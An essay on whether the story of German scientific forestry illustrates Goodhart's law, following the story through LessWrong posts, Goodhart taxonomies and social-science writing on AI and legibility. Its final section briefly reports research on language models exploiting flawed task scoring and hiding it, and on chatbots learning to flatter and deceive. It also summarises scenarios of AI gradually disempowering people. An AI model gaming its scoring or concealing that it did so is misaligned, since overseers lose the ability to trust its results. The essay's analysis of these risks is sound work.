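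LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had other standard examples of Goodhart's law. The forum's entry, *Goodhart's Law*, describes a Soviet factory that managers judged by how many shoes it made, so it made large numbers of tiny ones. In a LessWrong post, *The Importance of Goodhart's Law*, Soviet planners set a target for the number of nails, and factories made many tiny, useless ones. When the planners switched to weight, the factories made a few enormous ones. These stories take a sentence or two and make it immediately clear who changed their behaviour and why, so writers had little need of the forestry story to explain the law.

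### Legibility on LessWrong

Other LessWrong writers took up legibility without connecting it to Goodhart's law. The 2020 notes that quote both Rao and Alexander are mainly about Lou's argument in the samzdat essay "Man as a Rationalist Animal". In the passages that *Legibility* quotes, Lou calls legibility a kind of language that officials and scientists speak, so an objection in any other form sounds crazy to them. People with little power are the least able to translate their objections and the most likely to suffer from a bad plan.

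In an example from Lou's notes, planners expect a new city design to add ten years to people's lives, but residents complain that it will make it harder to see their friends. A planner who recognised both effects could reasonably choose the new design. Lou worries about a planner who sees no trade-off at all, because the residents have no studies to show that friendship matters. This is close to Manheim's point about lost dimensions, since a measure of life expectancy leaves friendship out. But in Manheim's account people change their behaviour to improve the number, while in Lou's example the number may remain accurate. In a reply to a reader, Lou applied the criticism to the rationalist community's own ideals, suggesting that much of what people call rationality is really legibility.

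Elizabeth Van Nostrand gave "legible" a more favourable meaning in *Epistemic Legibility* (2022), published on her blog Aceso Under Glass and on LessWrong. She checks factual claims in non-fiction books, and she calls an argument legible if readers can easily see what it claims, what evidence it rests on and how to test it. She insists that being legible is separate from being right. An exact figure for England's national income in 1700, given with the tax records behind it, is legible even if it is wrong. "Historically, England was rich" is much less legible, because a critic has nothing definite to check.

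Van Nostrand thinks the psychologist Carol Dweck is very wrong about how praise affects children, but admires her for describing her experiments clearly enough for critics to say where they disagree. Van Nostrand is harsher on the public health agencies that said early in the pandemic that the coronavirus was not airborne because its particles were larger than five microns. The agencies gave no source for this limit. According to Aceso Under Glass, a researcher spent dozens or hundreds of hours tracing it, probably to studies of tuberculosis, which has to reach deeper into the lungs than most infections.

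She took the word from Scott, but her inspiration was *Against the Grain*, his later book about the earliest states, not his account of forestry. At first she thought the book would be unusually easy to check, but when she went back to it, she found that Scott didn't define "state" until about halfway through, although his whole argument depended on it.

In Scott's account, officials made villagers legible for the officials' own purposes, whereas Van Nostrand wants writers to make themselves legible so that readers can challenge them. She still accepts part of Scott's warning, noting that a push for legibility can destroy value that is hard to explain. New ideas may need protection before anyone can state them precisely. Clear writers may also attract more criticism than vague ones because they are easier to argue with.

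Van Nostrand comes close to Goodhart's law, without naming it, when she describes advertisements for alternative medicine. Some begin with precise figures about the brain and proper citations, then move on to vague promises about a pill. If readers trust numbers and references, sellers have a reason to supply them whether or not they support the product. Legibility itself becomes a proxy for a sound argument, and people exploit it. By this point she is no longer discussing the forest.

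### A line or several branches?

A speaker in Statecraft's *The James C. Scott Memorial Episode* repeats a popular account of how Scott's ideas spread. The speaker was told that Rao discovered *Seeing Like a State* because his wife had to read it in graduate school, that Rao's essay led Alexander to write about the book, and that it then "got into the water supply". The speaker also found Scott through these two essays, which is direct evidence that some readers did. The claim that Rao prompted Alexander is second-hand. Even if it is true, it explains how readers found Scott but not how anyone connected him with Goodhart's law.

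The evidence fits several lines of influence better than a single one. Scott's 1998 book led to Rao's essay, which led to Manheim's use of legibility in 2016. Manheim's interest in Goodhart's law came partly from Garrabrant and Demski, and he and Garrabrant later left legibility out of their paper for AI researchers. Lou and Van Nostrand developed Scott's vocabulary in other directions. Scott, who knew the forest story better than any of them, had reached Goodhart's law independently by 2012.

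The story also spread among social scientists and critics of technology. In Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world*, the political scientist Henry Farrell lists several writers who have applied Scott's ideas to the internet. Among them are Maria Farrell and Robin Berjon, who use one of Scott's examples to compare a living ecology with the "plantations" of social media. They use the monoculture without Goodhart's law, the reverse of what Manheim had done.

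None of these writers explicitly calls the German forest an example of Goodhart's law. But by 2018, a LessWrong reader could find the forest in Alexander's review and a detailed account of how proxies fail in Garrabrant's post. Many people probably connected the two in conversations and passing remarks that left no citations to follow.

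## Is the forest an example of Goodhart's law?

It is hard to say exactly where Goodhart's law applies to the forest, because the German foresters relied on several measures. They forecast timber from tables, took a profitable first crop as a reason to keep planting spruce, and judged forest guards by how tidy their sections looked. These measures stood for different things and could fail for different reasons.

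The most precise test comes from Manheim and Garrabrant, who define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation collapses the statistical relationship between a proxy and the optimiser's intended goal. In their notation, *s* is a possible state of the world, *G*(*s*) is its value under the true goal, and *M*(*s*) is its score on the proxy. The person in charge, whom they call the regulator, cannot act on *G* directly, so he chooses a threshold *c* and accepts only states where *M*(*s*) is at least *c*. A forester who plants only species that promise a certain volume of timber per hectare is a regulator in this sense. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the relationship can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

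### Lucky first crops

In the regressional case, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, or *M* = *G* + noise. Anyone who picks the highest scores also picks cases with lucky errors. Suppose luck and lasting differences between plots contribute equally to the variation in their first crops. A plot that beat the average by 20 units would then, on average, have a lasting advantage of only 10, so a forecast that it would repeat its first crop would tend to be too high. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no imperfect measure can avoid this.

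Some German forecasts were probably too high for this reason, but luck explains little of the decline. Plochmann, the source for the figure of a 20 to 30 percent loss, wrote that pure spruce stands did worse because the soil had changed, which is not a random error. Garrabrant points out in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that when noise is the only problem, the option with the highest score is still the best bet. If noise had been the foresters' only problem, they would have been right to plant spruce and wrong only about how much wood to expect. A LessWrong reader objected in *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* that the noise-only case isn't Goodhart's law, since targeting the measure doesn't make it any worse.

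### Exhausted soil

In the extremal case, people learn a relationship under ordinary conditions and then rely on it where it no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms. In one, the model was always too simple, but the error was too small to notice. They write this as *M* = *G* + *G*′, where *G*′ is the error from simplifying. A curve can look almost straight over a short stretch, but a straight line fitted to that stretch will be badly wrong further along. In the other form, the relationship itself changes at some point *a*, so that *G* = *M* + *x* up to *a* and *G* = *M* + *y* beyond it.

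Suppose a forester made a yield table from first-crop spruce growing where broadleaf trees had stood. He might leave out humus and old root channels, because nearly every stand he measured had them. If he then used the table for the second crop, he would expect too much wood. This is close to the first form but doesn't match it exactly, because extremal failures are supposed to occur when the proxy itself takes an extreme value, and here the soil had moved outside the range he knew. The example is also partly hypothetical. Foresters were making tables before most of the large plantations existed, and Scott does not describe anyone using a table from first-crop spruce to forecast the second.

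The causal case fits better. Here the regulator's action changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal, as when someone builds so many windmills that they slow the wind. In Garrabrant's simple model, the proxy and the goal have a common cause, and someone raises the proxy without changing that cause. In an old wood, good soil produces plenty of timber now and probably will later, so a heavy crop is a fair sign of heavy crops to come. Foresters who planted spruce and cleared away dead wood got a heavier crop without improving the soil, and in fact made it worse.

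Garrabrant also suggests recognising causal failures by checking whether they disappear when people look for cases with a high score instead of creating them. A forester who looked for places where spruce already grew well would mostly have found places that suited it, but Plochmann was complaining about pure stands that foresters had planted outside the tree's natural habitat. Spruce on old beech land would have been a better example of causal failure than Garrabrant's own, such as eating caviar to become rich. He could think of few good examples, and said most of his "sound obnoxious".

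A smaller second crop doesn't prove that the relationship collapsed. Suppose three sites yielded 100, 80 and 60 units in the first rotation and 75, 60 and 45 in the second. Each site lost a quarter of its yield, but the first crop still predicts perfectly which site will do best. Plochmann's general figure doesn't establish a collapse, because a historian would need evidence that the heaviest first crops no longer predicted the heaviest later ones, or that spruce did better than mixed woodland at first and worse later.

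The mathematicians El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study what happens to this correlation as people push a measure higher. They distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong version, in which it harms the goal. Which version applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount, and a single percentage for all of Germany's spruce isn't enough to work that out.

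### Taxpayers, guards and trees

In the adversarial case, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the failure, often because the regulator has attached a reward or penalty to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the regulator's metric, and call the result a cobra effect.

The French tax on doors and windows fits Goodhart's law well. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott dates it to the Directory, the government of 1795 to 1799, and says it lasted until 1917. The tax gave householders a reason to have fewer openings, even though they wanted light and air. They could do without a window and keep the house the same size, so the number of openings became a poorer guide to size. Scott adds that the state could recover the lost revenue by charging more for each opening. The tax could go on raising money after the count was no longer a good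 guide to size, although a higher charge gave people even more reason to do without windows.

Spruce trees could not respond in this way. Villagers reduced the harvest by taking firewood, but they did it to keep warm and had no interest in the foresters' figures.

The forest guards are a more promising example, because inspectors judged them by how neat their forests were. A guard who hauled away dead wood improved the measure but harmed the soil. But if inspectors wanted neat forests for their own sake, the guards gave them what they wanted. Scott doesn't describe any guard who knew that tidying was bad for the trees and did it anyway to please an inspector.

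Writers disagree about whether Goodhart's law needs anyone to exploit the measure. Manheim distinguishes Donald Campbell's early observation that people exploit metrics from Goodhart's observation that inferences about an economy broke down when the rules changed. The blog post *goodhart as epistemologist* also treats gaming as a much more general problem than the one Goodhart described. Garrabrant, however, called adversarial behaviour the primary mechanism behind the original law. If he is right, the spruce forest is at best loosely related to Goodhart's own cases.

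*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) takes the broadest view. Its title refers to Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid for rat tails and residents began farming rats. The paper requires a regulator with a goal, a proxy for that goal, and agents that the regulator rewards or selects by the proxy. The agents don't have to be conscious, or "even active in any sense", but they must have more than one way of producing the proxy, including some that bypass the goal. Peacocks qualify, because peahens choose them by their plumage, and so do embryos that signal their quality to the mother's body.

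Tree species could qualify too. Foresters selected them for timber, and spruce produced a good first crop partly by using up the soil. John and colleagues even cite Scott on legibility to explain why regulators need proxies for goals they cannot observe directly. But a definition this broad covers almost any choice people make repeatedly on imperfect evidence. It puts the forest and the window tax in the same category, although they need different remedies.

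### The villagers' losses

The loss of grazing, fodder and firewood is a different problem, because the officials left the villagers out of the objective. They wanted timber and revenue, and did not use timber as a measure of how well villagers were living. The villagers' losses therefore do not mean that a proxy failed by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth explains how much damage such an omission can do, starting from a theorem by the AI researchers Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Suppose several good things compete for limited resources, and a planner maximises a proxy that counts only some of them. If the planner carries on to the end, everything the proxy leaves out falls to its lowest possible level, because any resources that still support it could go towards something the proxy counts. The theorem does not establish how long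 this takes. In the German forests it never fully happened, because villagers kept grazing animals and taking wood despite the rules.

Neth also gives a numerical example in which happiness and beauty matter equally, but beyond a certain point more of one means less of the other. A planner who starts with 3 units of each and counts only happiness ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If the same planner starts with 2 units of each, the end point is the same, but the total rises from 4 to 4.25. In both cases, a planner who counted both could have reached about 6.6.

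In the example, timber could replace happiness, and the villagers' uses of the woods could replace beauty. Showing that the foresters made things worse overall would then require a comparison with the old woods, not just with the best possible plan. Neth would count a fall in total value as a proxy failure, because the planner's success in the example depends on everything of value. But the planner's count of happiness could still be accurate. Likewise, a reader can object that the foresters harmed the villagers without claiming that they measured timber badly.

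### Too many knobs or too few

Weyl, the economist who later argued with Alexander about technocracy, proposed a different explanation of what goes wrong with planning. He wrote *Central Planning As Overfitting* (2018) with Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. They suggest judging how centrally planned a system is by counting its adjustable settings, or "knobs". They do not mention Scott or forests.

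In statistics and machine learning, overfitting means matching a model so closely to past cases that it does badly on new ones. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through ten points exactly and still be far off between them. Buterin and Weyl think planners make the same mistake when they have many settings to adjust and little experience to guide them. Their examples include economic models with hundreds of parameters and an American auction of radio spectrum that relied on an elaborate, opaque computer program. They prefer simpler rules, partly because these are harder to rig for a favoured group and easier for the public to understand.

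They admit that counting settings isn't enough, because common law has thousands of precedents, yet many opponents of central planning like it. They therefore also use VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that is roughly the largest number of situations in which someone could adjust the settings to get any combination of results. A system with many rules can still score low if most of them serve the same few purposes.

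Scientific forestry looks fairly good by these standards. A plan might call for trees of a single species and age, and a table that gave the volume of wood from a few measurements. The main fault of scientific forestry was closer to underfitting, since it left out soil, which turned out to matter. Manheim and Garrabrant list "overly parsimonious models" among the causes of failure in machine learning, and the foresters' tables had the same weakness.

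More variables alone would not have corrected the forecast. If every stand in the sample grew on good soil, a forester could have added twenty columns to his table and still not learned how spruce would grow on poor soil. He needed to see a second crop to learn that, perhaps eighty years later. Buterin and Weyl's point does apply to the forest here, because the foresters had too little experience of pure spruce to know whether their results would last.

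Buterin and Weyl's count of knobs also misses that equally simple rules can differ in how much they let people decide. They like property rights because an owner can decide what to do with a piece of land. A rule that everyone must plant spruce is just as short, but it takes that decision away. Buterin and Weyl acknowledge that a system can look simple or complicated depending on how one describes it. A year later, in his essay against technocracy, Weyl placed more emphasis on what formal systems leave out, which is much closer to what went wrong in the forest.

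### How much wood did the plan produce?

The foresters' stated aim, which Scott quotes, was the "greatest possible constant volume of wood". A smaller second crop means the volume was not constant, but another forest would not necessarily have produced more.

Suppose again that the first spruce crop yields 100 units of timber and the second 75. A forester who expected the second crop to match the first would have forecast 200 units in total, 25 more than he received. But a mixed forest would have had to average 87.5 units per rotation to match the spruce's total of 175. If it had averaged 80, it would have produced only 160.

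This comparison matters because some writers think a Goodhart example needs more than a broken correlation. *Constructing Goodhart*, a LessWrong post on formal models of the law, looks for cases in which optimising an almost-right measure gives worse results than not optimising at all. Such a model is surprisingly hard to build. Applying this standard to the forest would mean showing that the old woods, or a reasonable version of them, would have done better than the spruce.

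The yield that a mixed forest would need changes with the assumptions:

| Illustrative assumption | Total from spruce | Average a mixed forest needs per rotation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two crops, the second 20 percent smaller | 180 | 90 |
| Two crops, the second 25 percent smaller | 175 | 87.5 |
| Two crops, the second 30 percent smaller | 170 | 85 |
| Three crops of 100, 75 and 75 | 250 | 83.3 |

A longer period favours the mixed forest. If spruce stayed at 75 units after the first crop, a mixed forest giving a steady 80 would catch up after five rotations, or four hundred years, and then pull ahead. But a treasury that preferred early income would discount the later crops. With interest at 2 percent a year and prices unchanged, money that arrives eighty years later is worth about a fifth as much, so the mixed forest would need almost 96 units per rotation to match the first two spruce crops.

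These calculations also assume that both forests take eighty years to grow. If the mixed trees took 120 years, they would need to yield about 131 units per felling to match the spruce at 87.5 every eighty years. They might not be able to. Early results from long-term forestry trials showed pure spruce producing far more wood than any mixture on many sites in temperate and northern regions.

Changes outside the plantation can also distort the comparison. Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2014) used the region's oldest experimental plots in *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, and found that spruce and beech stands were adding 10 to 30 percent more volume than in 1960, mainly because of warmer weather and longer growing seasons. Under those conditions, a second crop that would have yielded 75 units might yield about 83 to 98, which could hide most of the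 damage to the soil. Beech grew faster too, so a fair test would have to compare spruce with other woods from the same years.

The same warming has since made the prospects for spruce much worse. Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) reports that Germany's standing stock of spruce fell by 17 percent between 2012 and 2022, while its stock of pine grew. It forecasts plenty of spruce until 2035, but only half the supply from 2050. Spruce would therefore look better to someone who added up the harvests in 2035 than to someone who did so in 2050, although much of the difference would be due to the climate, not worn-out soil.

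Anyone who calls the forest an example of Goodhart's law therefore needs to name the proxy, the goal and the time span, and say what the spruce should be compared with. They could claim, for example, that foresters on former beech land treated a heavy first crop of spruce as a sign that later crops would also be heavy, and that over three rotations the land produced less timber than similar mixed forests nearby. A historian would need harvest records from both kinds of forest over about 240 years to test this claim, and Plochmann's estimate covers only the spruce.

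## Where does the story appear in writing about AI?

Few writers on AI tell the forest story. More cite Scott or use "legibility" in his sense, and most of these are social scientists writing about governments and technology companies. AI safety researchers also use the word "legible", but often in a different sense.

### Two retellings

*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026), an article that applies anthropology to AI, has the fullest version of the story in writing about AI. Schmer-Galunder argues that developers build one culture's assumptions about people and values into their systems and treat those assumptions as universal. English dominates the training data, for example, so models pick up a particular cultural outlook along with the language.

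Schmer-Galunder uses the forest story to show where such uniformity can lead. Unlike Rao's version, this one includes the early success. Timber production and revenue rose, and the method became a world standard, before pests, storms and poor soil damaged the forests. The story leaves out the peasants, which is surprising in an article about communities that outsiders misread. It also repeats Scott's mistake about "forest death".

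Schmer-Galunder treats the story as more than an illustration, calling the parallels with AI "not merely superficial". The article draws a general rule from them, that optimising a complex system around a narrow metric destroys the conditions that sustain it. One forest can't establish that rule. The article's other examples of useful diversity are gut bacteria, investment portfolios, work teams and democracies, which work too differently to show a single mechanism.

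The article's best evidence comes from AI research. Shumailov and colleagues found that when developers train models on the output of earlier models, the later models gradually lose the complexity of the original data. This is much like the exhausted soil, because models that learn mainly from machine writing use up the variety that earlier models got from human writing and do not replace it. Cultural uniformity is a separate problem. A model could work reliably for decades and still misrepresent people whose language hardly appears in its data, just as healthy spruce would not have given the villagers back their grazing.

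Maria Farrell and Robin Berjon, in *We Need To Rewild The Internet*, tell the story at length, mainly to explain what happened to the internet. Their version includes the food, grazing and medicine that people took from the old woods, and stresses that owners could replace skilled local foresters with less skilled workers following simple instructions. The first harvest makes fortunes, but storms and insects then leave the replanted forests "all but dead". Farrell and Berjon compare that harvest to the internet's boom in the 2010s, when a few companies grew rich on the variety of the early internet and, in the writers' view, used it up.

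Farrell and Berjon describe a forest in much worse condition than Scott's evidence supports. They also draw a "timeless truth" from the story, that people destroy complex systems by simplifying them. The internet is an awkward example of this, because it depends on standard protocols that let very different networks connect, and Farrell and Berjon want those standards to stay global.

Their argument that concentration makes the internet fragile has better evidence than the forest story. In July 2001 a freight train derailed and caught fire in a tunnel under Baltimore. The phone company WorldCom had spread its traffic over several fibre networks in case one failed, but they all passed through that tunnel, and its East Coast and transatlantic phone lines went down. In 2016 hackers attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites by name, and dozens of major American sites stopped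 working. The forest story motivates the argument by making concentration feel dangerous before the technical details begin.

Farrell and Berjon mention AI only when they discuss competition law. They welcome regulators' efforts to find chokepoints in the supply of chips, data and computing power before a few companies dominate AI as they did the internet.

### AI safety without the forest

AI safety researchers have made very similar arguments without the story. In "What failure looks like" (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI would become very good at achieving whatever people can easily measure, and that over time this could steer society more than people's own intentions do. Christiano does not use the example of a plantation that produces excellent timber for eighty years, though it would illustrate his worry well.

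In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe another slow loss of control. They think economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people in order to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to paying workers. If AI takes over the work, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for instance, has little incentive to represent its citizens. The economy could still look healthy, because growth figures would not show how little of the growth served human needs.

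Kulveit and colleagues argue this from wages and spending, not forestry. They cite "Alexander, 2016", almost certainly Scott Alexander, for the idea that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. So they had probably read some of his work, but that piece predates his review of James Scott's book.

Neth, whose numerical example of happiness and beauty fits the forest story well, also asks when maximising a proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This eventually happens if the proxy omits something that is in reasonable shape now and whose collapse would make every achievable outcome worse than the present. For example, a university department that counts publications might gain from publishing more papers that are slightly less significant, but if the papers became worthless, no number of them would make up for it.

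Neth thinks AI makes optimising for a proxy more dangerous, because developers optimise their systems hard and deploy them widely. One example is chatbots that learn to flatter and deceive because users like the results. Neth cites neither Scott nor forestry, though the villagers' grazing would have been another good example of something a proxy left out.

People in the field could easily have come across the story. In September 2024 Vasco Grilo posted the first and last sections of the Slate Star Codex review on the EA Forum, and the first section opens with the forest. In 2019 Weyl drew on Scott's book to criticize alignment researchers, but he didn't mention the forest. Even so, the story did not become one of the field's standard examples.

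### Legible to whom?

In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), a LessWrong post, Wei Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it. Dai expects them to hold back an AI system while they know a legible problem is unsolved. Solving that problem may therefore do harm, because leaders could then release the system with other problems they don't understand still unsolved. Dai concludes that making an obscure problem clear to them may be worth almost as much as solving it.

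Several readers doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. Dai also restates Christiano's objection that working on an easily understood problem may teach researchers what they need to solve an obscure one. For example, learning to align today's models might be necessary for aligning much more capable ones.

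Dai's post treats legibility as protection and does not mention Scott. Scott's villagers, wary of taxes and conscription, often had good reason to stay illegible, whereas Dai wants powerful people to see more so that they will stop. Both writers describe authorities who act only on what they can understand. One of Dai's readers came close to Scott's complaint by worrying about how society decides what counts as a real problem. A reply suggested that this might be the most important illegible problem, and Dai included "the problem of illegible problems" in a later list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*.

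Dai's sense of "legible" has lasted, and writers were still linking to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* in May 2026. Other researchers call a model's answer legible if a person can follow and check its reasoning, such as the steps in a mathematical proof. This sense is close to the everyday one, as in legible handwriting, and readers can understand it without knowing Scott's work.

### The academic route

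Social scientists writing about AI took Scott's ideas directly from his work rather than through Rao or Alexander. Henry Farrell, Maria Farrell's brother, was already writing about those ideas in 2010, and he recalls in Programmable Mutter that he and Scott occasionally exchanged emails.

Farrell (2019) published *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine* on 25 November 2019, and says it grew partly out of conversations with the sociologist Marion Fourcade. He suggested that surveillance and machine learning would make China's government less efficient, when many people in Washington believed they would make it extremely efficient. He called his suggestion no more than a "plausible conjecture".

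The blog post *5 December 2019* reproduces the main passages. Farrell thought machine learning could worsen the blind spots Scott found in states. If the police watch one group more closely, they will arrest more of its members, and if a model is trained on those arrests, its predictions may lead them to watch the group more closely still. An authoritarian government has fewer critics who can point out the mistake. Farrell expected more discrimination against minorities such as the Uighurs, and planning disasters harder to see than the ones in Scott's book.

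Scott's history motivates this conjecture but can't confirm it, since none of his planners used machine learning. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes a more direct test by Eddie Yang, a doctoral student. Yang scored ten million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a Chinese company's model for detecting politically sensitive content. After decades of censorship, people avoided saying what they thought, so their posts were a poor guide to what they might say in a crisis. In Yang's simulations, training on more of the same data barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved the model's accuracy significantly.

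Yang's results support Farrell's point that censorship spoils the censor's own data. They don't show that the government is weaker overall, and one reader objected that it had stayed in power since 1949 without especially good information. The case is also more like the French window tax than the forest, because people changed what they showed the state in response to how it used the information.

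Fourcade and Gordon (2020), in *Learning Like a State*, argue that machine learning changes a basic part of Scott's account, in which officials had to simplify society before they could read it. With enough data, a government can leave society disorderly and use software to find the patterns. By the same reasoning, a forester who could scan every tree in a mixed wood would not need to plant trees in rows to count them, although he might still plant spruce for profit.

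Fourcade and Gordon do not find this reassuring, because officials who once used their own judgement increasingly defer to scores, and citizens find it harder to hold anyone responsible. Private companies supply many of the systems, including a tool that American criminal courts use to estimate risk. In a shorter version for the LPE Blog, Fourcade and Gordon also distinguish between asking a government to justify a decision and asking it to justify the data it collects. A judge might confirm that a risk score follows correctly from someone's arrest record without asking why the police made so many arrests in that neighbourhood.

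They propose that the people affected by a policy help decide what the government measures. They also say that government by data can do little about slow problems that "outlive the relevance of the current data". Neither version mentions the German forests here, though the soil under the spruce would have been a good example of such a problem.

*The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) extends the comparison to technology companies. Old bureaucracies put people into a few broad categories, while Netflix sorts its viewers into more than two thousand groups. Finer categories may describe people better, but people can't object to a category they don't know about.

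Lending in the United States shows the difference. Lenders once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, most of them Black, and anyone could see the boundaries on a map. A modern lender may judge applicants partly by their phone's average battery level. Applicants are unlikely to know this, so they can't easily organise against it. Some later work moves further from Scott's planners. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, for example, treats large language models as a social technology, like bureaucracies and markets.

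### Does AI need to simplify the world?

Writers who draw on Scott disagree about how well AI fits his account. Schmer-Galunder thinks AI reduces human life to narrow measures, but Farrell and Fourcade say machine learning discards much less information than the old bureaucracies did. In 2024 Farrell asked whether language models could capture some of the practical knowledge that Scott called metis. He wrote that a model simplifies the text it learns from but is not a set of rules like a planner's manual. He left open whether such models would ease or worsen the problems Scott described.

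*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) borrows Scott's point that standard measures make some things visible to an institution and hide others. A music service, for example, can't tell whether someone is listening at work or with friends. The paper optimistically proposes using language models to make more of this cultural context legible on a large scale. Scott would have had reason to worry about this proposal, because an institution that understands people better can also interfere with them more effectively.

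Horning is much more suspicious in *The slovenly wilderness*. Horning read Scott's book after seeing the researcher Ali Alkhatib apply it to algorithms. The essay argues that AI companies want to replace local knowledge with systems they own. Horning doubts they will fully succeed, because people will probably develop new tricks to make the systems work, as the two fixers did to keep Scott's East German factories running. Meanwhile, people whom a model describes badly will suffer from its decisions. Horning's examples from Scott are planned cities and Tanzanian villages, not forests.

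Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* reaches a related conclusion, drawing on Hayek and the philosopher Michael Polanyi instead of Scott. It argues that some economic knowledge does not exist until somebody tries something. Sony's surveys found no demand for a portable tape player that couldn't record before it launched the Walkman in 1979. More surveys would not have found any, because people wanted the product only after they saw it.

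A reader replied that Scott was more relevant than Hayek, because AI can make planning more ambitious without making it perfect. With better sensors and language models, a government might attempt plans that used to be too difficult, and do a lot of damage. This objection applies even if the optimists are right about how much AI can understand.

Other papers use Scott in passing. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites him to explain why governments alone are not enough to govern AI, and why spreading decisions among many groups may be better. The paper uses his history as evidence, so the old objection to his choice of cases applies.

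*The Khipu Problem* (2026), a paper on institutional legibility, and *Metis AI* (2026) both list Scott in their references. *Metis AI* also lists Manheim and Garrabrant, whose paper on Goodhart's law did not cite Scott. At least one AI paper therefore lists both Scott and work on Goodhart's law, but that isn't evidence that anyone has used the forest as an example of the law.

### Power and omission

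The academic writers worry mostly about who holds power, while AI safety researchers worry mostly about what an optimiser leaves out. A social media feed that maximises the time people spend on it raises both concerns. Someone following Neth would say that time is a poor proxy for what users value, and would look for a better measure or stop optimising before doing so causes harm. Farrell and Fourcade would ask why the company gets to choose the goal, and they note that such companies resist changing their algorithms even when regulators ask.

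Fixing one problem may not fix the other. A company could build a feed that serves its users perfectly but gives them no say in it, and users could vote for a goal that leaves out something important. The forest story includes both problems because the foresters neglected the soil and shut out the villagers. Each group of writers can therefore draw its own moral from it.

The division is not absolute. *Gradual Disempowerment*, for example, comes from people who work on AI safety, but it is about power. In its scenario, people lose the ability to resist because nobody needs their labour any more. This resembles Scott's fourth condition for disaster, a society too weak to resist.

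### Watching AI models cheat

Researchers can now measure directly whether AI systems pursue the wrong target, so they no longer need a historical example to show that this can happen. Neth cites experiments in which Gao and colleagues (2023) trained AI systems to maximise a simplified measure of success. They found that as the systems scored higher on the measure, their true performance eventually fell. Neth also cites evidence that language models exploit flaws in the scoring of coding and problem-solving tasks, and hide it.

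A model that cheats on a task is more like a householder avoiding the window tax than a spruce tree. The forest story is more useful for thinking about harm that appears long after an apparent success. Neth considers a cautious strategy of maximising a proxy while things seem to be improving and stopping when they get worse, but warns that the effects may be delayed. A forester who followed this strategy would have seen no reason to stop during the first eighty years. The story makes such a delay easy to imagine, but only long-term observation of AI systems could show whether they fail in the same way.
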